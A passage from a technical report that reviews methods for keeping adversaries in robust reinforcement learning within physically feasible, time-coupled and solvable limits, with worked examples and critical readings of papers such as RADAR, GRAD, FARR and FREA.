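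Squashing stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, so the density of δ is the density of the proposal divided by the determinant of the map's Jacobian (its slope, in one dimension). This determinant does not depend on the network's parameters, so it drops out of an ordinary policy gradient. SAC must include it because the objective also rewards randomness in the perturbations, which is calculated from the density of δ.

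*α-projection* leaves permitted proposals unchanged and moves the others in a straight line towards c until they reach the set. With a single coordinate this is the same as clipping, but with two or more, proposals in different directions from c reach different points on the boundary, which preserves some of the gradient that ordinary projection loses.

Both methods need a central point with some room around it. When a robot's foot is in the air, the ground can't push on it, so the set contains only zero and the program has to handle that case separately. Radial squashing also failed with SAC on one of the robot-arm tasks, where it scored −2.26 compared with 18.49 for projection with a penalty, and Kasaura and colleagues don't know why.

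### Masking, truncation and rejection

If the adversary chooses from a list, the program can *mask* the options that are currently impossible. Suppose the adversary tampers with one of three meters, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first meter is out of reach. Masking sets the first probability to zero and divides the other two by their sum, which gives 0.6 and 0.4. The training update has to use these new probabilities.

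For continuous perturbations, the equivalent is a *truncated distribution*, which sets the density outside Δ(s,a) to zero and divides the rest by Z, the probability that a proposal lands inside. For the car's adversary, Z is 0.0062. If the set is an interval and the proposals are normally distributed, there are exact formulas for Z and for the log-probability and entropy of the truncated distribution, and the program can sample from it directly.

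Leaving out Z can stop the adversary from learning. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, compares the probability of each recorded choice before and after an update, and usually removes the incentive to change it by more than 20%. Suppose an update moves the mean of the car's adversary from −3° to −2.9°. The original density at a recorded perturbation of −0.5° rises by 28%, so PPO would stop trying to increase it. But Z rises by 32%, so the perturbation has become 3% less likely. Unlike the stretching factor in radial squashing, Z does not cancel out, because it depends on the mean, which the update changes.

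*Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions* (Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2025) compares training with the original and corrected densities on two navigation tasks and a simulated quadrotor. Training with the original densities mostly failed, while the exact formulas for intervals worked well with both PPO and SAC. However, on the quadrotor with PPO and a set bounded by flat faces, the original densities did slightly better than the corrections.

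The corrections for such sets are approximate, because Z has no simple formula. Stolz and colleagues replace the set with a box inside it, a box around it, or a mixture of both. The mixture gave the most accurate Z, but the outer box often produced the best policies. The outer box overestimates Z, which they suspect helped because very small values of Z made the calculations unstable.

*Rejection* produces the same truncated distribution by drawing proposals until one is permitted. It only requires checking whether a perturbation is in the set, so the set can have any shape, including several separate pieces. The car's adversary would need about 160 draws on average. This number grows as the adversary improves, because moving its mean further outside the set concentrates the accepted draws closer to the edge but also makes them rarer.

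Hung, Sun and Hsieh (2025), in *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs*, penalise actions outside the feasible set. They store each rejected action as a training example in which the state stays the same and the learner receives a fixed penalty, which moves later proposals towards the set. In most of their comparisons, the method solved between 100 and 100,000 times fewer quadratic programs than its competitors. Stolz and colleagues limit the waiting time by switching to a random walk inside the set after 100 failed draws. The walk is slower on average but always finishes, and it requires the set to be convex.

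### Penalties and multipliers

A penalty can also replace the enforcement step. The simulator then applies the raw proposal, and the adversary loses reward for the part that lies outside the set. The gradient and probabilities are those of an ordinary unconstrained method, without projection. But the policy also trains on impossible perturbations when the adversary learns that they earn more reward than the penalty takes away.

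A *Lagrange multiplier* adjusts the penalty on violations automatically, raising it while the average violation is above a tolerance and lowering it while the average is below. This still controls only the average, so with a tolerance of 0.01° per step, the adversary could obey the limits for 999 steps and exceed them by 10° on the next. Hung and colleagues make the same objection to methods that limit a policy's long-run average cost, which do not enforce the constraint at every step.

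For the physical sets in this report, clipping or truncation is usually enough when the limits are independent intervals, and clipping is simpler. Sets whose coordinates depend on one another need projection or α-projection, and irregular sets need rejection. In each case, the designer should store both the proposal and the perturbation, and add a mild penalty if many proposals fall far outside the set.

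### A price on disturbance instead of a limit

*Taming the Adversary* charges for the size of every disturbance, whether it is possible or not. With costs in place of rewards, the adversary tries to maximize

$$J=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\lVert w_t\rVert^2\big]}$$

where c is the controller's cost and w the disturbing force. The method takes the logarithm, which turns the ratio into a difference. The adversary then gains from a larger force only if the cost grows faster, in percentage terms, than the squared force. The controller's update keeps its usual direction.

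A one-step example shows that this incentive can be odd. Let the cost be c₀ + kw², where w is the adversary's force and c₀ is the cost without any disturbance. The ratio of cost to squared force is then k + c₀/w², which is highest when the force is almost zero. To avoid dividing by values near zero, the algorithm adds 1 to its estimates of both the cost and the squared force. With this change, the adversary would choose the maximum force if k is greater than c₀ + 1, and zero force if k is smaller. The method keeps a fixed maximum force of 2.5 for a single pendulum on a cart and 5 for a double pendulum.

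The experiments used 20 training runs per method. The tests replaced the trained adversary with a constant force or changed masses, so they measure how well robustness transfers to new conditions rather than worst-case performance. The table gives average costs, where lower is better.

| Pendulum | Test | Ratio method | Best alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double | No force | 0.08 | 0.91 (random forces) |
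| Double | Force of 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random forces) |
| Double | Force of 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (Pinto and colleagues) |
| Double | Force of 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (Pinto and colleagues) |
| Double | Light lower link, heavy upper link | 6.17 | 1.65 (probabilistic action) |
| Single | No force | 1.91 | 0.59 (Pinto and colleagues) |
| Single | Force of 6 | 34.14 | 28.48 (Pinto and colleagues) |

At a force of 4, the double pendulum fell in 8% of runs with the ratio method and in at least 54% with each of the main alternatives. The method had no advantage on the single pendulum, which is easier to keep from falling. *Taming the Adversary* suggests that the method helps most where an unrestrained adversary would make training fail.

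Because the penalty depends only on size, a realistic push of 5 carries 25 times the penalty of an impossible push of 1. A designer could combine the penalty with a feasible set that excludes the impossible push.

### RADAR

Amiri's *Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the most direct statement of adversarial training with a state- and action-dependent set. Its method, RADAR, restricts every perturbation to a set Δ(s,a) that enforces physical feasibility. The policy maximizes its worst-case return, subject to a limit d₀ on its worst-case safety cost.

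The adversary is an LSTM, a network with memory, so it can plan disturbances that build up over time. At each step it receives the true state, the policy's previous action and its own previous perturbation. It outputs the mean of a normal distribution, and the program draws a sample from that distribution and clips it to the set. The adversary and the policy both learn with PPO, with two adversary updates for each policy update. Amiri reports that five adversary updates made training unstable.

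A multiplier λ puts a price on the policy's safety violations. The policy's objective is its return minus λ times its safety cost, and after each round

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c-d_0)\big)$$

where J_c is the measured safety cost under attack and η a step size. This multiplier restrains the policy. It plays no part in keeping the adversary inside Δ(s,a), which is the job of the clipping.

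In the first of two tests, a simulated car must keep its lane on a straight highway while the adversary adds up to 0.1 radians (5.7°) to the steering angle in either direction. Each step the car spends more than 1.5 m from the centre counts as a violation, and the limit is 10 violations in 200 steps. In the second, the policy sets the voltages of generators on a 14-bus power grid while the adversary shifts each voltage reading by up to 0.05 per unit, or 5% of the nominal voltage. The limit there is 50 violations in a simulated day.

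The table compares RADAR with three earlier approaches. RSRL combines safety constraints with an adversary that has no memory.

| Method | Lane-keeping reward, no attack | Lane-keeping reward, worst case | Unsafe episodes, lane-keeping | Unsafe episodes, grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | 233.1 | 189.4 | 47% | 58% |
| Randomized smoothing | 214.2 | 182.6 | 62% | 71% |
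| RSRL | 239.2 | 207.8 | 33% | 42% |
| RADAR | 242.5 | 221.7 | 24% | 31% |

Without an attack, RADAR scored only about 1% lower than ordinary training, which scored 245.3. RADAR took 22.4 hours to train, compared with 12.3 for ordinary PPO.

Amiri's headline figures, a worst-case reward up to 35% higher and over 80% fewer safety violations, come from comparisons with a version of Pinto and colleagues' method with the same kind of adversary but no safety constraint. Compared with RSRL, the worst-case reward is 7% higher, and the share of unsafe time steps is 28% lower in lane-keeping and 19% lower on the grid.

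Amiri defines the lane-keeping reward as minus the squared distance from the centre, which can never be positive, so the reported return of 242.5 is impossible. The grid returns have the same problem. In one passage, Amiri gives RADAR's advantage over the method of Pinto and colleagues as 1.8 times at the largest disturbance, but elsewhere gives 35% as the maximum at any disturbance size. The "worst case" is the lowest reward in 100 episodes against a newly trained adversary. A stronger adversary might do more damage, and the figure may partly reflect chance because it comes from a single episode.

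### What the feasible set contributes to RADAR

The sets in RADAR's experiments hardly depend on the state or the action. For lane-keeping, the physical limit is ±0.1 radians and the norm bound is also 0.1. The perturbation is a single number, so these are the same set. For the grid, the norm bound limits the length of the whole error vector to 0.05, and the physical limit restricts each error to ±0.05. No entry of a vector can be larger than the vector's length, so the physical limit removes nothing from the norm ball. If the program applies only the physical limit, the set is a box, which is a norm ball with p = ∞, and it is the same in every state.

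The only remaining source of dependence is saturation. The simulator also clips steering angles to the actuator's range and voltage readings to the sensor's range. Amiri argues that a steering offset of 0.1 radians is feasible because it stays within the actuator's limits, but that depends on the command. If the car's wheels turn up to 20°, saturation would matter only for commands above about 14°, which a car should rarely need on a straight highway. A voltage reading with a 5% error is probably well within any sensor's range. The other methods appear to use the same simulator, so saturation would affect them too.

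The grid's limits also don't include the electrical laws that connect its readings, so the adversary may produce combinations of readings that the grid's error checks would reject.

RADAR's definition also uses Δ(s,a) for attacks on observations, which happen before the policy chooses the action a. This causes no problem in the experiments because the limits are constant. If they varied, the designer would have to use the previous action or a set that depends only on the state, like the B(s) of Zhang and colleagues.

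Amiri's ablations change one part of the method at a time, but none removes the feasible set. They replace the adversary's memory with independent attacks at each step, vary the safety limit d₀, or change how λ adjusts. Without the memory, safety violations rose by 41% under attacks that persist for more than 10 steps. The comparison with RSRL doesn't isolate the set's effect either, because RSRL differs in its adversary's memory, its treatment of feasibility and its safety cost. Unsafe lane-keeping episodes fell from 33% to 24%, which Amiri attributes to memory and feasibility together in one place and to memory alone in another.

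Amiri also attributes RADAR's small loss of nominal performance to an adversary that "does not waste capacity on impossible adversarial patterns". The experiments cannot support this, because a norm ball of the same size would have allowed nearly the same patterns. The experiments are better evidence for the effects of the memory and the safety multiplier. Testing the feasible set would require a task in which it differs substantially from the ball, and two training runs that are identical except for the feasible set.

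## Limits that link one time step to the next

A feasible set that contains only realizable perturbations can still allow impossible sequences of them. For example, a drone simulator might update every 20 milliseconds and let the adversary pick any wind between −3 and 3 m/s at each update. Each of these winds can occur, but an adversary that picks them separately can alternate between 3 and −3 m/s, reversing the wind 50 times a second, which no real wind does.

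Designers exclude such sequences with limits that span several time steps. A *rate limit* caps how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next. A *total budget* caps the sum or number of perturbations over a run. A *recovery time* makes the adversary wait after each attack, as when an attacker has to regain access to a system.

### Adding the past to the state

These limits make the feasible set depend on earlier perturbations, which the state s usually doesn't record. This breaks the *Markov property*, the requirement that the current state contain everything from the past that affects what can happen next. The robust Bellman equation relies on this property. A designer can restore it by adding a record m of the relevant past to the state:

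| Limit | Record m | Perturbations allowed now | Record after the step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate limit L | Last perturbation | Within L of m | δ |
| Total budget B | Remaining budget | Size of δ at most m | m minus the size of δ |
| Recovery time of T steps | Steps left to wait | Only δ = 0 while m is above 0 | T after an attack, otherwise m − 1 (never below 0) |

If g is the rule that updates the record, the best worst-case value satisfies

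$$V^{*}(s,m)=\max_a\ \min_{\delta\in\Delta(s,m,a)}\ \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^{*}(s',g(m,\delta))\big]$$

The set depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so it is rectangular again. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same technique in safe reinforcement learning, where the budget limits the policy's own safety costs. It discounts later costs, so it divides the remaining budget by γ after each step.

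A designer could also ignore the links between steps and keep only the limits on each individual step. *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) points out that the guarantee then stays valid but becomes more pessimistic.

A rate limit can conflict with the other limits. Suppose the lane-keeping car's policy commands 16° and the adversary adds δ = 4°, so the wheels reach their 20° stop. If the policy commands 20° at the next step, δ can't be above 0°. But with a rate limit of 1° per step, δ can't be below 3° either, so the feasible set is empty. The designer can avoid this by using δ to represent the steering fault itself instead of its effect on the wheels. The fault then stays near 4° and changes slowly, while the simulator cuts off any part the wheels can't carry out.

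### A wind that changes slowly

Suppose the wind acting on a drone can change by at most 0.1 m/s per step. If the last wind was 2 m/s, the next one lies between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s. At each step, the policy picks a correction c, then the adversary picks the wind w, and the error is |w − c|.

| Policy | Worst error if the wind can jump | Worst error with the rate limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction, c = 0 | 3 | 3 |
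| Correct for the last wind | 6 | 0.1 |

If the wind can jump between time steps, the last wind contains no information about the next one. Correcting for the last wind is risky because the wind can go from 3 to −3, so training favours making no correction. With the rate limit, a policy that makes no correction still has a worst error of 3, because the adversary can build up to the full wind in 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. A policy trained with the rate limit could have kept the error to 0.1.

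To do so, the policy needs the wind from the previous time step. A drone without a wind sensor has to estimate it from its recent movements. If it can't, no fixed correction does better than c = 0, and the rate limit doesn't improve its worst case.

### Temporally coupled perturbations

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, brought rate limits into adversarial training for simulated robots. Their adversary has to obey two bounds:

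$$\lVert \delta_t\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad \lVert\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon$$

The first bound keeps each perturbation inside the usual norm ball of radius ε. The second limits how much the perturbation can change from one time step to the next, to at most ε̄. This limit is mostly set to ε/5, so the adversary needs ten steps to go from one side of the ball to the other. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the second bound has no effect.

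A steady push often does more harm than an alternating one. In one second, an acceleration of 1 m/s² moves a free object 50 cm if it is steady, but only about 1 cm if it reverses every 20 milliseconds. The rate limit prevents these rapid reversals but still allows the steady push.

Their training method, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of policies and another of adversaries:

1. Play every policy against every adversary and record the returns.
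2. Compute an equilibrium of this table, which assigns each policy and each adversary a probability.
3. Train a new policy against adversaries drawn with these probabilities, and a new adversary against policies drawn in the same way.
4. Add both to the collections and repeat.

GRAD's policy can't specialize in beating the latest adversary. The proof that GRAD approaches an equilibrium covers runs of limited length with a finite set of actions, but the robots in the experiments have continuous actions.

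The tests used five simulated robots and attacks on observations, actions or both. Liang and colleagues trained adversaries from scratch for each policy. The table gives average rewards under the strongest attack on actions. AR-PPO is a version of Tessler and colleagues' method. ATLA alternates between training the policy and training the adversary. Its two rows show separate policies, each facing the kind of attack it trained against.

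| Method | Attack | Hopper | Walker | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AR-PPO | Uncoupled | 1,235 | 1,305 | 1,523 | 1,120 | 1,117 |
| AR-PPO | Coupled | 974 | 1,120 | 1,439 | 679 | 585 |
| ATLA | Uncoupled | 2,872 | 3,108 | 3,994 | 2,752 | 3,120 |
| ATLA | Coupled | 2,625 | 2,780 | 3,815 | 3,382 | 3,092 |
| WocaR-PPO | Uncoupled | 2,943 | 3,269 | 3,840 | 3,345 | 3,419 |
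| WocaR-PPO | Coupled | 2,673 | 2,860 | 4,018 | 3,260 | 3,132 |
| GRAD | Uncoupled | 3,039 | 3,298 | 4,016 | 3,569 | 4,106 |
| GRAD | Coupled | 3,125 | 3,179 | 4,320 | 3,619 | 4,156 |

AR-PPO and WocaR-PPO did worse against coupled attacks than uncoupled ones in nine of ten cases. The uncoupled adversary may use every coupled sequence too, so it must have failed to find the best ones. Liang and colleagues suggest that the rate limit helps the adversary by narrowing its search. When they varied this limit, ε̄, for attacks on WocaR-PPO's observations, the damage peaked at 0.02 and fell as the limit became looser, even though a looser limit only adds options.

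GRAD was best in every column under both kinds of attack. It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from the coupling. ATLA also trained against coupled attacks and did worse, so the collections of opponents or the amount of training may matter more. GRAD trained for 10 to 20 million steps, compared with 2 to 10 million for ATLA.

A further test applied the rate limit to the average of the last ten perturbations. GRAD scored 2,869 on the hopper and WocaR-PPO 2,256. The record m for such a limit has to contain several past perturbations instead of one. (RADAR's recurrent adversary also remembers its past perturbations, but its feasible set doesn't depend on them.)

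### Slow changes in the robot itself

Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs*, applied a rate limit to physical parameters such as mass, which change slowly through wear. They varied three parameters per robot, scaled each to the range 0 to 1, and let the adversary move them by at most 0.001 per step. They proved that the Bellman recursion converges if the policy observes the current parameters. Without this information, the best policy may need memory, and the proof does not apply.

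The table averages results across five robots, on a scale where ordinary training scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. M2TD3 is an earlier robust method whose adversary can change the parameters freely at every step.

| Adversary in training | What the policy sees besides the state | Worst case, slow changes | Worst case, fixed parameters | Average, fixed parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
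| Free | Parameters | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| Rate-limited | Parameters | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| Rate-limited | Previous state and action | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Rate-limited | Nothing | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |

Comparing the second and third rows isolates the effect of the rate limit, because both policies receive the parameters. Under slow changes, the average score rises from 1.39 to 3.07, but much of the increase comes from the hopper, where the score rises from 1.51 to 7.79. Without the hopper, the average rises from about 1.36 to 1.89. On the humanoid, the rate limit lowers the score.

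The rate limit also lowered the worst case under fixed parameters from 1.31 to 0.39, possibly because training rarely included the extremes. The adversary takes 500 steps to move a parameter from the middle of its range to the edge. The policies that received only the state lack the convergence guarantee, but they did almost as well under slow changes as those that received the parameters.

### A bound that grows

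Rate limits are still not standard. The action-robust method of Nie and colleagues, from 2025, bounds each step separately. The most direct successor to GRAD is a method by Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, for policies that must also keep a safety cost low. It makes the limit on changes grow with the size of past perturbations:

$$\bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\lVert\delta_{t-1}\rVert$$

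The record must now include the current limit ε̄ as well as the last perturbation. This rule represents an escalating attacker, and it suits wind less well because the limit never shrinks. If ε̄ starts at ε/5, α is 0.1 and the adversary perturbs at full strength, ε̄ reaches 2ε after 18 steps. From then on, the adversary can reverse direction at every step.

TCRL trains a network to estimate the highest safety cost that false observations could cause and keeps this estimate below a threshold. It also discourages regular patterns in the rewards that an attacker could learn to exploit. In a task where a ball-shaped robot must run fast within safety boundaries, TCRL had an average safety cost of 1.56 under the coupled attack, compared with 29.32 for a policy trained against an uncoupled attacker and 241.54 for one without robust training. TCRL had the lowest cost under this attack in all four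 tasks.

These results are weak evidence that modelling the coupling helps. TCRL's cost estimate covers every false observation in an ordinary norm ball and doesn't use the growing limit. In all four tasks, an uncoupled attack designed to maximize cost also harmed TCRL more than the coupled attack did. The coupled attack was supposed to lower rewards too, but TCRL's rewards were higher under it than without any attack. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's caution, though a poor attack could also explain it.

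### Budgets and timing

With a total budget, the adversary has to decide when to attack. *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) measures how much this choice helps the adversary by comparing two attackers. The first may change the action by at most b at every step, while the second has a budget B that it can divide in any way over H steps. The paper sets b = B/H, so both have the same total.

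The second attacker plans ahead by running a copy of the policy in a copy of the simulator for H steps and computing a harmful perturbation for each step. It then shrinks the sequence to fit the budget B, applies the first perturbation, subtracts its size from B and plans again for the remaining steps. After H steps, the budget resets to its full value.

In a simulated moon landing with B = 3 and H = 5, only the attacker that planned ahead reduced the rewards noticeably. With B = 5, both attackers did, but the one that planned ahead reduced them much more. Its advantage shrank at larger budgets, where spreading the budget evenly was enough to make the policy fail. Most of the budget went to the vertical engine. In one run, the craft touched down, took off again and hovered, wasting fuel until the run ended.

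A total budget doesn't limit any single step, so an attacker with a budget of 5 units could use all of it at once, while an attacker limited to 1 unit per step could not. A realistic feasible set usually needs a per-step limit as well. If the budget refills all at once at the start of each window, the attacker can also use one full budget on the last step of a window and another on the next step. Refilling the budget gradually would reduce this problem.

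Lee and colleagues attacked trained policies but didn't train policies against the attacks. Planning at every step would slow training, especially because their program replays the run from the beginning to update the copied simulator. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), an attack on driving policies, caps the number of perturbations per run, partly because training defences takes fewer resources when there are fewer attacks.

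### Disconnecting power lines

Grid operators follow the *N−1 principle*, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line or power plant. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) turned this requirement into a game for a competition on a simulated grid. An opponent disconnects lines, and the policy reroutes power and adjusts generation.

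The opponent can attack only ten lines, one at a time. Each attack lasts four hours, during which the policy can't reconnect the line. The opponent can attack once per 24-hour period, and each attack uses one unit of a budget that grows at every step. The record m must therefore contain the line that is out, the hours left, whether the opponent has already attacked in this period, and the budget. Because the periods are fixed, the opponent can follow an attack late in one period immediately with another at the start of the next.

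The opponent picks a random time in each period and a random line, favouring lines that carry more current than usual, and it doesn't learn. Omnes and colleagues wanted attacks that were dangerous but spread across the grid and hard to predict. They tested entries from this competition and an earlier one without an opponent. A score of 0 means doing no better than a policy that never acts, and 80 means completing the scenario.

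| Policy | Opponent in its competition | Score without opponent | Score with opponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| rl_agnet | Yes | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | Yes | 63.97 | 52.42 |
| lujixiang | Yes | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | No | 58.21 | 19.10 |
| Simple baseline | – | 25.75 | 10.76 |

The entries from the competition with an opponent kept more of their score under attack, but different teams built them with different methods, and only one strong entry came from the other competition. Omnes and colleagues also simulated losing each of the ten lines at every step, to see whether the grid was prepared for it. By this measure rl_agnet was clearly the best, while binbinchen and lujixiang were no better than the simple baseline. These two probably relied on reacting well after a line failed.

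Omnes and colleagues left trained opponents to future work. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) used reinforcement learning to train such an opponent to find harmful attacks on winning competition entries. Adversarial training against this opponent then made the policies more robust.

### False observations that obey the dynamics

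An attacker who falsifies observations may have to keep them consistent over time. If a car's reported position jumps by 20 metres in a tenth of a second, a detector can raise an alarm even if each position is plausible on its own. The detector can check whether successive observations agree with the laws of motion, just as the residual test for power grids checks whether readings taken at one moment agree with each other.

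Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, limit the attacker by how easily a detector could notice the attack. Let ρ be the probability distribution of the sequences of observations and actions that the policy experiences without an attack, and ρ_ν the distribution under an attack ν. An *illusory attack* lowers the policy's return as far as possible, subject to

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\Vert\,\rho_\nu)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\rho}\left[\log\frac{\rho(\tau)}{\rho_\nu(\tau)}\right]\le\epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

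where τ is a sequence. If the divergence is zero, the attack is *perfect*, and even an ideal detector can only guess. The limit applies to the probabilities of whole sequences, so no list of allowed readings at each step can express it. The record m has to contain the policy's full history of observations and actions.

In their simplest example, a run starts in state 1 with probability 1/3 or state 2 with probability 2/3, and the policy chooses one action. Its average return is 1 without an attack. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces this to 0, but the policy then sees state 1 in two thirds of runs instead of one third, which reveals the attack. In a perfect illusory attack, the attacker reports the wrong state every time in state 1 and half the time in state 2. The policy then sees state 2 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, the same as without an attack. Because this requires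 the attacker to report the true state in a third of runs, the policy's average return is 1/6 rather than 0.

In longer tasks, consistency restricts the attacker much more. For a perfect attack, Franzmeyer and colleagues use symmetries of the task to choose a false starting state. For instance, a pole that leans right might appear to lean left. They then compute every later observation by applying the system's real dynamics to the false state and the policy's actual actions, which requires an accurate model of the dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic, the attacker has no choices left after the first observation. The policy receives observations of an ordinary run while the real system does something else. The attacker has more freedom when ε_KL is small but positive, and can find such attacks using reinforcement learning with an adjustable penalty on the divergence.

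The experiments used four simulated control tasks and a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3%. The detector caught earlier attacks, including one based on the work of Zhang and colleagues, almost every time, but rarely caught illusory ones. The earlier attacks did more damage than illusory ones when detection was ignored, but illusory attacks did the most damage on average when detected attacks counted as harmless.

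Ten people also watched videos of two of the tasks. They easily recognized the earlier attacks as suspicious but flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal runs. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference.

Existing defences helped less against large perturbations. Randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the observations, improved performance under attack by an average of 61% with a perturbation budget of 0.05 but only 15% with a budget of 0.2. For adversarial training, the improvements were 10% and 8%. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, newer defences based on image-generating models can cope with large norm-ball attacks too.

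Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't train policies against illusory attacks. Such training could offer only limited help against perfect ones, because the policy's observations follow the same distribution with and without the attack. Any caution the policy learns would also apply when nobody is attacking. The paper therefore also recommends protecting the sensors and their connections in hardware.

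## Excluding situations that no policy could survive

A perturbation can be realizable and still leave the policy no action that prevents failure. If a lorry pulls out five metres in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s, the car will hit it however it brakes or steers. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, point out that even a manoeuvre that is rational for the driver who makes it can leave the other car no way to avoid a collision.

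Several methods therefore restrict the adversary further, to solvable situations, which most of these papers call "feasible". Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the returns of different actions, and if every action ends in the same crash penalty, the returns don't differ. An adversary rewarded for crashes will learn to create such unsolvable situations. Mei and colleagues warn that training on them can make a policy overly cautious or stop it from learning at all.

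### The locked cabinet

Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022) use a small game to show how the caution arises in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*. An adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets. The left is easy to reach, the middle is harder, and the right is locked. A robot doesn't know where the bowl is and can only decide whether to try to fetch it, and it receives a penalty if it tries and fails.

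Suppose success scores 2 points on the left and 1 in the middle, failure scores −1, and not trying scores 0. A robot that tries with probability p has a worst case of −p, because the adversary can put the bowl in the locked cabinet, so its best policy is never to try. Without the locked cabinet, the worst case is p, and the best policy is always to try. If the bowl is never in the locked cabinet in practice, training against all three locations has produced a useless robot.

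Their method, FARR, removes such options without requiring the designer to list them. Let θ be the adversary's choice, U(π,θ) the return of policy π under that choice, and λ the lowest return that counts as success. The permitted set is

$$\mathcal{F}^{\lambda}=\{\theta:\ \max_{\pi}U(\pi,\theta)\ge\lambda\}$$

In the cabinet game, λ = 1 excludes only the locked cabinet. FARR penalizes the adversary for choosing a θ outside the set by recording a large constant C in the game's payoff table instead of the policy's return. The adversary tries to minimize this number, so when C exceeds any achievable return, an unsolvable θ is always worse for it than a solvable one. Lanier and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game is also an equilibrium of the game restricted to solvable choices, provided at least one solvable choice exists.

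To test whether θ is solvable, FARR trains a separate policy on that θ alone and checks whether the policy reaches λ. If training misses a policy that could reach λ, FARR wrongly discards a solvable case. Even when each θ is solvable separately, one policy may not be able to handle them all. For example, if the robot could open only one cabinet, it could learn to find a bowl that was always on the left or one that was always in the middle, but no policy could guarantee finding the bowl without knowing where it was.

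### What FARR achieved

The Lava World experiment uses a 5 × 5 grid with a small platform surrounded by lava. The adversary hides a goal, possibly in the lava. The agent loses 1 point for each step that doesn't reach the goal and 15 points for stepping into lava, which ends the run. A run lasts at most 20 steps. If the goal is in the lava, the agent loses 20 points by searching the platform until time runs out, but fewer by stepping into the lava immediately. These unsolvable cases do provide a learning signal, but it wrongly reinforces stepping into the lava.

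Ordinary max-min training produced a policy that immediately jumps into the lava. So did training on randomly placed goals, because most possible positions are in the lava. Lanier and colleagues also tried an adversary that maximizes *regret*, the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's own. This reduces the adversary's gain from lava goals, but a policy that searches without finding the goal still has a regret of about 5, so the adversary kept placing some goals in the lava. FARR had the best worst-case return over the solvable goals.

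The other experiments used three simulated robots. The adversary set the two parameters of the probability distribution from which the simulator drew a new horizontal push at every step. Ordinary max-min training consistently failed because the adversary chose pushes that no policy could withstand. FARR did well at all three values of λ tested on each robot, whereas random variation and regret did well only in some cases. The tests used the same λ as the training, so they don't show what happens if the designer chooses λ badly. Lanier and colleagues recommend setting λ to the lowest average return that an ideal policy would earn in the conditions expected after deployment.

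FARR limits parameters that stay fixed for a whole episode. The pushes vary from step to step, but the adversary chooses their distribution before the run starts and can't react to the robot's state. FARR looks for new values of θ by random search and must also train an extra policy for each one it considers. For the robots, each of these policies took 6 to 7 million simulator steps to train. Testing every perturbation at every time step this way would be far too slow.

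### The largest feasible region

Chen, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *FREA*, use a test that is fast enough to run at each step. Before adversarial training begins, they estimate the *largest feasible region*, the set of all states from which some policy could still avoid a collision. Let h(s) be positive if state s violates the safety limit and negative otherwise. The region is then

$$S_f=\{s:\ V_h(s)\le 0\},\qquad V_h(s)=\min_{\pi}\max_t h(s_t)$$

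The maximum is taken at the worst moment of a run, so good driving elsewhere cannot make up for a crash. Minimizing over policies then gives the one whose worst moment is least bad. S_f is the *sub-zero level set* of V_h.

FREA learns V_h from 300,000 recorded interactions between a car and the surrounding traffic. Two driving programs controlled the car, and a third of the data came from runs with an adversary. One network, Q_h, estimates the worst future value of h after each action. A second network, V_h, is trained to match Q_h, with overestimates weighted nine times as heavily as underestimates. This pulls V_h towards the value of the best recorded action in each state. V_h is defined over every possible policy, but its estimate is based on little information about evasive manoeuvres that neither driving program tried.

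The estimate also depends on an arbitrary constant, M. FREA sets h to −1 when the car is more than 0.1 m from every other vehicle, and to M = 18 otherwise. With exact values and no discounting, every V_h would be −1 or 18, and the size of M would not matter. A network, however, averages over states it can't tell apart. With M = 18, the average reaches zero if one in 19 of those states leads to a violation; with M = 12, it reaches zero at one in 13. Chen and colleagues report that the learned region is unstable under different settings, which they attribute mainly to limited data.

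The adversary controls selected cars near the policy's car and earns reward for reaching a point on its route where the two could collide. FREA switches between two objectives:

- If the policy's car is inside the region now and at the next step, the update favours actions that increase the adversary's reward.
- Otherwise, the update is meant to favour actions that bring the car back into the region. (As printed, the formula has the wrong sign and would do the opposite.)

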